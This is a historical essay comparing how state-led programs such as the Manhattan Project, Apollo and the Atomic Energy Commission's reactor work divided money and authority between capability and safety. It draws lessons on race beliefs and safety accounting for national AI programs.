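# How state-led technology programs funded safety alongside capability, and what it means for national AI efforts

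## The programs and how their safety spending can be counted

A state-led program is a technology effort whose goals, money and main decisions come from a government, even if others do the work. Since the 1940s, governments have used such programs to build atomic bombs, reactors, Moon rockets, air-defense computers, ciphers and biological weapons, usually in the belief that a rival was building the same thing. In each program, someone had to divide money, staff and authority between making the technology work and preventing accidental harm to people. Governments that now fund, test or direct AI development face the same choice.

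The two programs people think of first are the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, noted that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, for causes such as cancer, solar power, and nutritional supplements. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for the Congressional Research Service, compared the two programs with the less celebrated energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

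| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy technology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
| Sponsor | US Army | NASA | Department of Energy and its predecessors |
| Rival or threat | Germany | Soviet Union | Oil embargo and high prices |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal outlays, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
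| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, Haydn Belfield calculates that a modern American AI program at 0.4 percent of GDP would cost roughly $84 billion a year.

The historical figures are less certain than the table suggests. Stine puts the Manhattan Project's peak year at 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it at 1944. For Apollo, NASA has published totals of both $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation, probably because analysts disagree about which related projects to count.

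Stine also compares the programs' goals. The Manhattan Project had one goal, to build a bomb. Apollo also had one goal, to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely to Earth, so a crew's death would have counted as failure. Environmental effects were a minor concern in both programs. The energy program had to account for those effects and for commercial buyers, and it never settled on a single goal.

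The size of the remaining programs is harder to estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission ran both civilian and military nuclear work from 1946 until Congress broke it up in 1974. The Air Force built missiles and air-defense computers against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the National Security Agency, founded in 1952, has made and broken codes largely in secret. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) and the National Nanotechnology Initiative were civilian efforts with no military opponent to race. The nanotechnology initiative began in 2001, and 13 agencies spent about $1.3 billion through it in fiscal 2006.

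### Capability, safety, reliability, security

Capability is what a technology can do for its sponsor, such as its explosive yield, payload, code-breaking power or speed. Safety means preventing unintended harm to workers, users or the public. This excludes deliberate harm, so the destruction of Hiroshima was not a safety failure in this sense. Reliability is the chance that a system does what it is meant to do when needed. Security is protection of the system against people who try to steal, misuse or subvert it.

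Safety and reliability are different properties, though engineers often treat them as the same. A bomb that explodes every time is perfectly reliable but unsafe to store. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter, therefore requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. The weaklink, a part without which the weapon cannot detonate, helps meet the second requirement. Designers make it fail early in a fire or a crash, before the barriers around the firing system give way, so that the damaged weapon is safe because it no longer works.

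Conversely, a system can endanger people even when every component works, as happened at a chemical plant in England. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes a computer there that controlled both the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had been added, when the cooling water flow was starting to increase. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

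Capability can also advance faster than safety. The Air Force kept its Atlas F missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union, in underground silos and raised them to the surface by elevator for firing. Leveson quotes an Air Force handbook on one silo whose designers forgot that the crew would have to lower the fueled missile after a drill. The counterweights were inadequate for this. The drive mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile fell and blew the silo apart. Four of the fleet's 71 missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational.

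The Manhattan Project delivered its bomb in about three years and kept Congress almost entirely uninformed, but Wellerstein notes that Soviet spies penetrated it deeply despite its security.

### Three ways to count

The easiest number to find is a budget line with safety in its name. For fiscal 2006, the nanotechnology initiative reported spending $37.7 million, or 3 percent of its total, on research into environmental, health and safety risks. Congress's auditors checked the projects behind that figure in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) and found that 22 of the 119, worth about $7 million, did not mainly study the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these studied how to use nanomaterials to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Without the 22, the share drops to about 2.4 percent. But the auditors also found that the figure left out relevant work, either because an agency outside the usual research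 funders had paid for it or because the project had another main purpose. By GAO's later review, the reported share had reached about 5 percent for 2010, but for 18 percent of the projects reviewed, the auditors still could not tell whether risk was the main subject.

Many programs never had a separate budget line for safety. Brookings divides the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945 by site and function: $1.19 billion for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford, $74 million for the Los Alamos laboratory, and the rest for materials, research, overhead and heavy water. These sums include safety spending, such as what the project paid its doctors, but don't list it separately.

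Another approach is to count people. Staff numbers survive in organization charts even where budgets are secret, and they show whether anyone worked on safety full-time. Nobody did on the first Atlas and Titan missiles. The Air Force made every designer and manager responsible for safety, so a headcount would be near zero even though some safety work was done. The main weakness of a headcount is that it doesn't measure how much influence safety staff had. At another Atlas silo, managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice while oxygen was building up, and the fire destroyed a missile. NASA had a safety staff in January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch. *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, records the investigators' surprise that no witness had mentioned that staff in many hours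 of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

The largest sums are usually in the engineering budget, as the embedded safety cost of backup systems, testing and shielding. Of the three, this is probably the closest to what protects people, but it is the hardest to measure because it also serves other ends. A second guidance computer, for example, protects both the crew and the mission. Some of the spending does nothing for safety. Leveson points out that spare capacity and wide margins raise reliability without necessarily raising safety, and can make a system less safe. A tank built to hold far more than its working pressure may bring new dangers of explosion if it does rupture.

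The safety share puts such figures on a common scale:

**safety share = identifiable safety spending ÷ total program spending**

Suppose a rocket program spends $1,000 million, including $10 million on its safety office, $60 million on backup systems and $80 million on tests. Counting only the office gives a safety share of 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. Including backups and tests raises it to (10 + 60 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 15 percent. An accountant who counts only half the testing as safety, because the engineers would have run the other half anyway to find out whether the rocket flies, gets 11 percent. The share also depends on which total is used for the program's spending. For Apollo, any given amount of safety spending is a share about a quarter smaller of NASA's higher total than of its lower one. A safety share is close to meaningless without a list of what went into it, and two programs are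 comparable only if the same things are counted in both.

Even a carefully counted share measures only effort, some of which may be wasted. The English reactor needed no research program. Leveson writes that if the engineers had foreseen the sequence, they would simply have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve, a change that costs almost nothing. She cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety in a project's earliest phases, when a program has typically spent little of its money. Late spending may be high because the early decisions were bad. Investigators of the Atlas accidents found so many faults that repairs would have cost more than the missile was worth to the Air Force. It retired the whole system and sped up the successor, Minuteman, which became the first weapon with a formal safety program written into its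 contract. If the Air Force had paid for the repairs instead, Atlas would have had a high safety share.

### Belief in a race

Competitive pressure is the belief that a rival may reach the goal first, whether or not the rival is close. It affects safety mostly through schedules, since a test or a redesign takes weeks as well as money. The Air Force handbook that Leveson quotes attributes some Atlas launch failures to managers who went ahead despite contrary indications because they were behind schedule. Such decisions depend on what officials think the rival is doing, so formal models of races treat each side's information about the other as a separate variable. American officials were wrong about what a rival was doing on at least two occasions.

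The first concerned Germany. For most of the war, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the Manhattan Project's scientists and administrators firmly believed that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. They had reason to believe it, since German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938 and German industry would go on to produce the war's first jet fighters and ballistic missiles. The Nuclear Museum quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, as later explaining that he had to assume a full German effort unless he had "positive knowledge to the contrary." That knowledge did not come until November 1944, when an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not got past research. The last fears faded only in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

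Historians still argue over how hard the Germans tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading authority, holds that the scientists did as much as their materials allowed. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, disagree and conclude that Germany never started a bomb program, so it had none that could fail. Both sides agree that the Nazi state made no industrial-scale attempt. Popp and colleagues cite a German budget of about 10 million marks, against $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, and reckon that a mark burdened the German economy about as much as a dollar burdened the American one. On that basis, the United States spent 200 times as much as Germany. The American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test came in July, and by then, Wellerstein writes, the planners' attention had shifted to Japan.

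The other error was the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, ahead of the United States, and Soviet leaders boasted of more. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), American agencies forecast that 140 to 200 Soviet missiles would be ready on their launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, better intelligence led them to make a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. Even 10 to 25 may have been too high. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile at only four launchers, all at one site. The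 gap had in fact favored the United States. Meanwhile, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the alarm of 1957 had helped start or speed up about a dozen American strategic weapons programs.

Belfield adds the case of the Soviet Union, which assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It expanded its own program partly for that reason, although Nixon had shut the American one down. Belfield argues more broadly that imaginary races do lasting damage by bringing dangerous technology forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the intercontinental missile by about five years. Those intervals are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but there is much better evidence that the fears affected spending and schedules.

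Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Houghton writes that American officials and scientists agreed the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that had learned from the German case to discount its rivals would have been proved wrong within five years.

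## Safety as a service to production in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's doctors had to work at the same wartime speed as its scientists and engineers. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, wrote in its official history (1946) that its medical program aimed to "facilitate the progress of the Project by safeguarding the health of the employees." The doctors got staff and money where illness might delay production, but they had much less influence where protecting people would itself cause delay.

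### Two groups of doctors

In the spring of 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which developed the first nuclear reactors, began to worry about their life expectancy because they knew that many early experimenters with radioactive materials had died young. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014) says that the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, responded by setting up a Health Division, the project's first medical group, under Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California. Its two equal objectives were to protect the workers and the public. But Stone depended on the Manhattan District for money and for permission to do research. He was also under pressure to accept prewar industrial limits on radiation because construction of the plants had already begun.

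In the spring of 1943, General Groves created a separate Medical Section inside the Army's chain of command and put Stafford Warren in charge. Warren was a radiation specialist who had worked extensively for Eastman in Rochester and knew the demands of industrial production. According to the museum, Groves was frustrated that the scientists' concern with hazards that were still abstract threatened to slow the weapon's development. The District gave a more bureaucratic reason, that the Army was taking over the research contracts and needed a qualified physician on its staff. Both explanations may be true. Warren became Groves's confidant and personal physician, and his relations with Stone's group were strained.

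Neither group was an independent safety authority. Warren's industrial doctors recommended examinations and measurements to the contractors through the Army's area engineers, then reviewed the results. Stone's group supervised Chicago, the pilot plant at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, and the plutonium works at Hanford, but its work had to satisfy Warren. At Hanford, each operating department was primarily responsible for the radiation safety of its own work. Secrecy made all of this harder, because the District restricted the exchange of information between sites so tightly that researchers had great difficulty avoiding duplicate work.

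### Tolerance doses, badges and urine samples

Laboratories and some plants were already using the materials when medical research on them began, so the doctors based many of their tolerance doses, the exposures they considered safe, on existing limits. For gamma rays they adopted a provisional prewar limit of 0.1 roentgen a day (the roentgen measures how much radiation ionizes air). For uranium dust they used the limit for lead, 150 micrograms per cubic meter of air. They derived the plutonium limit from the US Public Health Service's limit of 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. Researchers estimated that plutonium stored in the body was about a tenth as toxic as radium, so they allowed 1 microgram. The District called such values arbitrary and expected to revise them.

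At Clinton and Hanford, everyone who entered a radiation area carried two pocket meters and a film badge. Technicians read the meters daily and developed the film every week or two. If the meters showed more than 0.1 roentgen, staff looked for the cause at once. To check the air, technicians drew it through a device that deposited the dust on metal foil, then measured the foil's radioactivity. At Dayton, Ohio, where Monsanto made polonium for the project, exposed workers gave urine samples every week. Protection was cruder at the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which produced phosgene, a poison gas, and relied on workers trained to recognize its smell. The permitted concentration was one part per million, about the level at which the Manhattan District thought the nose was the most accurate detector. A change in the chemical process in May 1945 nearly eliminated the hazard.

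These systems had large gaps. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), the health physics groups were often understaffed and could not keep up with routine monitoring, and women often received no dosimeter. In some records, a zero means nobody took a measurement. Urine tests for plutonium began at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos in 1945 and elsewhere only from 1946, although Hanford had been making plutonium since late 1944. The project paid less attention to chemicals than to radiation.

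The District nevertheless concluded that its methods gave "complete protection" to people working on the reactor process, and that there was no evidence of injury from the process's special hazards. It reached this judgment after about three years, mostly from blood counts and physical examinations, so it could not account for cancers that take decades to appear.

### What the medical program cost

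The District published medical costs for most of its large sites up to mid-1946. The table totals them, starting with the plants where the money went mainly to industrial medicine.

| Item | Cost | Running total | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion plants, Oak Ridge | $660,846 | $660,846 | 0.03% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | $994,000 | $1,654,846 | 0.08% |
| Clinton Laboratories | $368,000 | $2,022,846 | 0.10% |
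| Polonium plant, Dayton | $243,000 | $2,265,846 | 0.11% |
| Hanford, operating phase | $2,581,159 | $4,847,005 | 0.24% |
| Community care, Oak Ridge | $2,829,349 | $7,676,354 | 0.38% |
| Medical care, Hanford construction camp | $1,724,000 | $9,400,354 | 0.47% |
| Hospital buildings and equipment, Hanford and Richland | $1,908,700 | $11,309,054 | 0.57% |

The first five items come to about $4.8 million, a safety share of roughly 0.24 percent. More than half of that is the Hanford figure, which the District reported twice, once as the cost of industrial medicine and once as the total net medical cost of the operating phase. The second label seems right. Medical services in Richland, the village built for Hanford's workers, cost $3,394,758 to run and brought in $813,599 in fees, and the difference, $2,581,159, is exactly the Hanford figure. The figure therefore includes the village's dentists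 and maternity care, and it should count only once. Without it, the share falls to 0.11 percent. The true share for industrial medicine at these five operations is probably between 0.11 and 0.24 percent.

Even the industrial figures include a lot of ordinary medicine. About 65 percent of the patients treated at the diffusion plants, and about 75 percent at Clinton Laboratories, had illnesses or injuries unrelated to their work. The plants treated colds and minor injuries because a worker who saw the company doctor lost less time. Community care also served production. The District offered families at Hanford complete medical care to attract workers to an isolated site and keep them there. Adding that care and its buildings more than doubles the share, but very little of the extra money reduced the dangers of making a bomb.

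The total also leaves out some work that was clearly safety. The District had no separate costs for research on radiation and toxic materials, because the universities had combined it with their other research. It had no breakdown for medical services at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and it covered Los Alamos and ordinary accident prevention in other volumes. The missing Chicago costs may matter most, because the laboratory's medical division had about 90 of its 2,500 employees at peak employment, or 3.6 percent. The District attributed the large medical staff to hazardous experiments and high turnover, so Chicago was probably not typical. Still, 0.24 percent is a poor estimate of what the whole project spent on health protection.

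### Safety inside the engineering

The construction budget covered most of what protected people at Hanford. The Manhattan District considered engineering design the most important factor in operating the plant safely. Operators dissolved the irradiated uranium and extracted the plutonium by remote control from behind concrete. Automatic controls could stop the equipment if radiation exceeded the tolerance level.

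The project also relied on distance for safety. Groves had planned to make plutonium in Tennessee, but he moved the full-scale plant to Washington State partly because an accident at Oak Ridge could have endangered Knoxville. His criteria for the new site ruled out any town of 1,000 people within 20 miles. Richland was 30 miles from the plant. The construction camp was closer, and the District decided to empty it once operations were under way.

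Nobody separated these costs from the rest of Hanford's $390 million. For illustration, if protection took 1 percent of that, it would be $3.9 million, nearly as much as the five medical programs combined, and if it took 10 percent, it would be $39 million, raising the project's safety share to about 2.2 percent. There is no clean way to choose a percentage, because nobody could have run the separation plants for long without shielding. Some of the protection was optional, though, since the Soviet plutonium works soon operated with much less of it.

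The most famous precaution at Hanford protected production more than people. Physicists in Chicago had designed a reactor with about 1,500 tubes for uranium, and engineers at DuPont, the company that built and ran Hanford, increased the number to 2,004. The first reactor started in September 1944 but lost power within hours because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont got the reactor running again by loading uranium into the extra tubes. The spare capacity made the reactor more reliable, so counting it as safety would overstate safety's share of spending.

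The engineering protected the surrounding area less well than it protected the operators. The District reported that its monitors had never found hazardous concentrations in the air around the reactors and plants. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017) notes that the waste was hard to contain and that many scientists underestimated its environmental effects. Large amounts of radioactive material reached the Columbia River at Hanford and the Clinch River in Tennessee.

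### Where schedule and secrecy came first

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, nearly went ahead without a serious plan for fallout. Planning concentrated on the blast until the last weeks, when two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, pressed the point that radioactive dust could fall on people living nearby. Warren and the laboratory's doctors, Louis Hempelmann and James Nolan, then arranged for monitors in the surrounding area and for about 160 soldiers with vehicles to evacuate residents if necessary. Nolan later recalled that when he took the plan to Groves, the general asked whether he was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Nobody warned the ranchers downwind, because a warning would have revealed the test.

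Diplomacy largely set the date of the Trinity test, because President Truman wanted the result before he met Stalin at Potsdam. The project's meteorologist had preferred dates later that week, and thunderstorms on the night of the test delayed it by only an hour and a half. The radioactive cloud drifted northeast, and monitors measured high radiation in a canyon about 20 miles away. The next day they found a family living near the canyon whose house they had missed, but the Army evacuated no one.

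Five days after the test, Warren told Groves that the dust had been potentially a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He proposed that any similar test take place where nobody lived within 150 miles. The monitors and trucks had cost very little, but waiting for better weather would have delayed the test by days, and Warren had no authority to insist on it.

The two fatal radiation accidents at Los Alamos happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the race with Germany can't explain them. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working at night with only a guard present, testing how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction. He was stacking bricks that reflected neutrons back into the core when he dropped one on top. He died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules but kept the wartime shortcut of doing such experiments by hand. On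 May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos moved these experiments to remote control only after this second accident, though Hanford had used remote control since 1944 for work that couldn't be done by hand.

Plutonium inside the body was a slower danger. In August 1944, a young Los Alamos chemist named Donald Mastick accidentally swallowed about ten micrograms. Hempelmann pumped his stomach. Plutonium was so scarce that Mastick had to recover it from the contents himself, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The doctors could measure plutonium in a worker's urine, but they didn't know how to estimate from that how much was still in his body. Even in 1946, the District had a urine limit for polonium but none for plutonium.

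Doctors working with the project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947 without telling them what it was. Eleven of the patients were in Rochester, where doctors also injected six people with uranium. The government kept the experiments secret for decades. In a supplement covering the second half of 1946, the Manhattan District (1947) recommended research to the new Atomic Energy Commission that included further studies of plutonium in human subjects and whole-body irradiation of human subjects. An accountant would have to classify the injections as safety research because their purpose was to protect workers, even though they deliberately exposed patients who had nothing to do with the project.

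### The calculation about the atmosphere

The project's most consequential safety work needed no plant or medical staff. In July 1942, at a Berkeley meeting led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The explosion could heat nitrogen nuclei until they fused, and the fusion might release enough heat to spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who wrote in his memoirs that they agreed the bomb must never be made unless the calculations firmly showed it could not explode the air or the sea.

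Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found that the idea didn't work. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, but it also loses energy, because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation. The question is which happens faster:

**safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain**

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after Trinity. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than it was likely to be. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could make the air. Electrons also lose energy by scattering light, which widened the margin. The three physicists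 still thought more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

This work took some of the time of a few theorists, and its cost was trivial next to the $4.8 million medical program. If Compton's account is right, it was also the only safety work in the project that could have stopped it. That account is open to doubt, because Compton published it in 1956 and Bethe always maintained that the danger had never been real. The people who checked the calculation were also designing the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing it. They don't seem to have decided beforehand how large a safety margin would be enough. Numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion came only with postwar weapon design. The answer was reassuring, so Groves never had to decide whether to accept an unfavorable one.

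## Reactor safety under agencies that also built reactors

In January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories, along with the job of making bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactors to private companies and gave the AEC two more jobs, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. This dual mandate made one agency responsible for both advancing a technology and judging its dangers.

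The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the hurry to develop it mostly to a fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race." Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation might kill the industry before it got started.

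A regulatory staff inside the AEC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application to build a reactor. Neither could stop a project, because the AEC's five commissioners made the final decision. In 1956, the committee had grave reservations about a proposed breeder reactor near Detroit, a type that makes more fuel than it consumes. The commissioners approved construction anyway. Ten years later, two pieces of zirconium, installed as a safety measure to spread out the fuel if it ever melted, broke loose and blocked the coolant. Part of the fuel melted, though the damage stayed inside the plant.

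### Research on emergency cooling

Most commercial reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel and could melt it. Experts trusted the containment building of a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. They became less sure in the mid-1960s, when utilities began ordering reactors of 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200.

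Reactor orders rose from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, so the caseload per employee more than quadrupled (7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7). The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition."

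In October 1966, at the advisory committee's urging, the AEC asked a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge, to study what would happen if a core melted. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded institutions. J. Samuel Walker, writing as the nuclear regulators' own historian, reports in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that Ergen warned the advisory committee that this membership might make the findings too optimistic. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues considered dissenting, then accepted a revised text.

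The Ergen report came out in October 1967, about ten months late. It was the first official public admission that molten fuel might break through containment, perhaps within hours or days. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which would spray or flood the core with water after a pipe broke. The task force judged the existing systems good enough, but its evidence came from small laboratory experiments. The AEC's press release announcing the report included none of its findings. The AEC also withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to obtain.

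The AEC was counting on a new test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), for better evidence. Engineers would run a small nuclear core, deliberately break a coolant pipe and measure whether the emergency water cooled the fuel. The regulators needed the results but had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*. The AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the money. Its director, Milton Shaw, was a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program.

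Shaw's most important project was the breeder reactor, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal." The White House Bureau of the Budget, looking for savings during the Vietnam War, refused to fund large increases in safety research. Its officials asked why costs should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. Shaw therefore had to choose which research to fund. AEC spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970.

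By 1970, Shaw had moved safety research money away from the reactors that utilities were building and toward one that was years from commercial use. Research on the two together cost about $30 million that year, so someone looking only at the total might have seen little change since the mid-1960s. Shaw's staff also ignored the regulators' requests for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed. Walker thinks that even strong protests over the budget would have been futile, because the commissioners supported Shaw's priorities. A separate research budget would have helped the regulators only if the commissioners had been willing to protect it.

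### Why LOFT was ten years late

| When planners made the estimate | First loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Winter 1968 |
| 1967 | 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual date | December 1978 |

Money was only one cause of the delay, and Walker doubts that it was the main one. Engineers also redesigned the reactor twice. In 1965, they changed the fuel tubes from stainless steel to a zirconium alloy to match the new commercial reactors. The original plan was to let the core lose its water and study the damage, but in 1967, after the Ergen task force's work, the AEC changed the experiment's purpose to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent that damage.

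Shaw blamed the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, for weak management and for failing to hire enough good engineers. Scientists in Idaho blamed Shaw, and the Idaho laboratory's history supports their account. Shaw had stopped work on the reactor to impose the strict quality standards he had learned in the Navy. He estimated that a nuclear plant needed to meet as many as 5,000 engineering standards, but professional groups had written only about 100 specifically for reactors. Some suppliers refused to bid on a coolant pump because the requirements were so strict. Construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970.

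Phillips argued that a reactor built to have an accident didn't need the same quality as a commercial plant. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin the results. His concern was reasonable, because an unplanned failure might have made an expensive test impossible to interpret. But utilities kept building reactors while they waited for LOFT, so the delay also harmed safety.

Reactor manufacturers thought much of this research was unnecessary. Theodore Rockwell, another veteran of Rickover's program, led an industry group that reviewed the AEC's plans. He complained that researchers were studying very unlikely accidents and that the results came too slowly to help designers. The worst case in the AEC's analysis was an instant, complete break of the largest coolant pipe, and Rockwell objected that "things don't break that way." The regulators answered that they couldn't rule out such a break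 and that earlier experiments had helped them review designs. Manufacturers were also unwilling to pay for more of the research themselves.

### The tests of 1970

The first bad news came from a much smaller apparatus in Idaho called Semiscale. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor, and was heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. In four tests in November and December 1970, researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a simulated pipe break, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. The researchers reported "little or no cooling."

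Semiscale had a single coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four, which gave emergency water other routes to the core. The tests therefore didn't show that a commercial plant's emergency cooling system would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the computer models that regulators used to approve those systems.

Experiments at Oak Ridge added to the concern. Manufacturers had said that the metal tubes around the fuel would hold up below 2,700°F, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that the tubes became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes could shatter, and the core might then collapse into a mass that water couldn't cool.

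Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set a task force to work on the problem in March 1971 and wanted no public discussion until it reported. Its chairman, Stephen Hanauer, soon learned that eight of the twelve Idaho researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. The laboratory had taken the Semiscale apparatus apart to build a better version but had no money to reassemble it.

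The AEC kept the results even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw it. The timing was awkward because the committee was pressing for faster licensing and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. Two committee members then heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, after which Seaborg wrote to the committee. On May 26, 1971, *The Washington Post* put the tests on its front page. Seaborg also asked the budget office to restore money for light-water research. The office offered $2 million, but one of his senior managers thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

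On June 19, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. The fuel tubes could not exceed 2,300°F in an accident, and designers had to assume that the first water injected would miss the core. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their peak operating temperatures, and therefore their power, by 2 to 8 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, attacked the rules as inadequate, and some of the AEC's own researchers privately had the same doubts. Public hearings began in 1972 and took up 135 days. The final rule lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

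Walker argues that the technical problem was real but solvable, and that the AEC did itself more harm by trying to reassure the public before it understood the test results. The tests still improved the rules. If the AEC had kept the tests quiet, it would have been under much less pressure to act.

### Two agencies after 1974

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry also wanted a separate regulator, which it hoped would issue licenses faster. Nixon asked Congress to create one after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975. A second agency took over research on new reactors and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

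The law also gave the regulators a research office of their own, which they had lacked under Shaw. It created the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC, and under *42 USC 5845* the office's director may report directly to the commissioners.

When LOFT finally ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. Less than four months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant without a large pipe breaking. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators didn't realize that water was escaping. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

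Rockwell had been right that the research concentrated too much on an unlikely cause. The accident also showed how important emergency cooling was, since the core would probably have survived if the operators had left the system alone. The NRC responded by studying small leaks and operator errors and by tightening its rules on training. It also set up an office to collect reports of malfunctions, because nobody had passed on information about earlier, similar problems at other plants.

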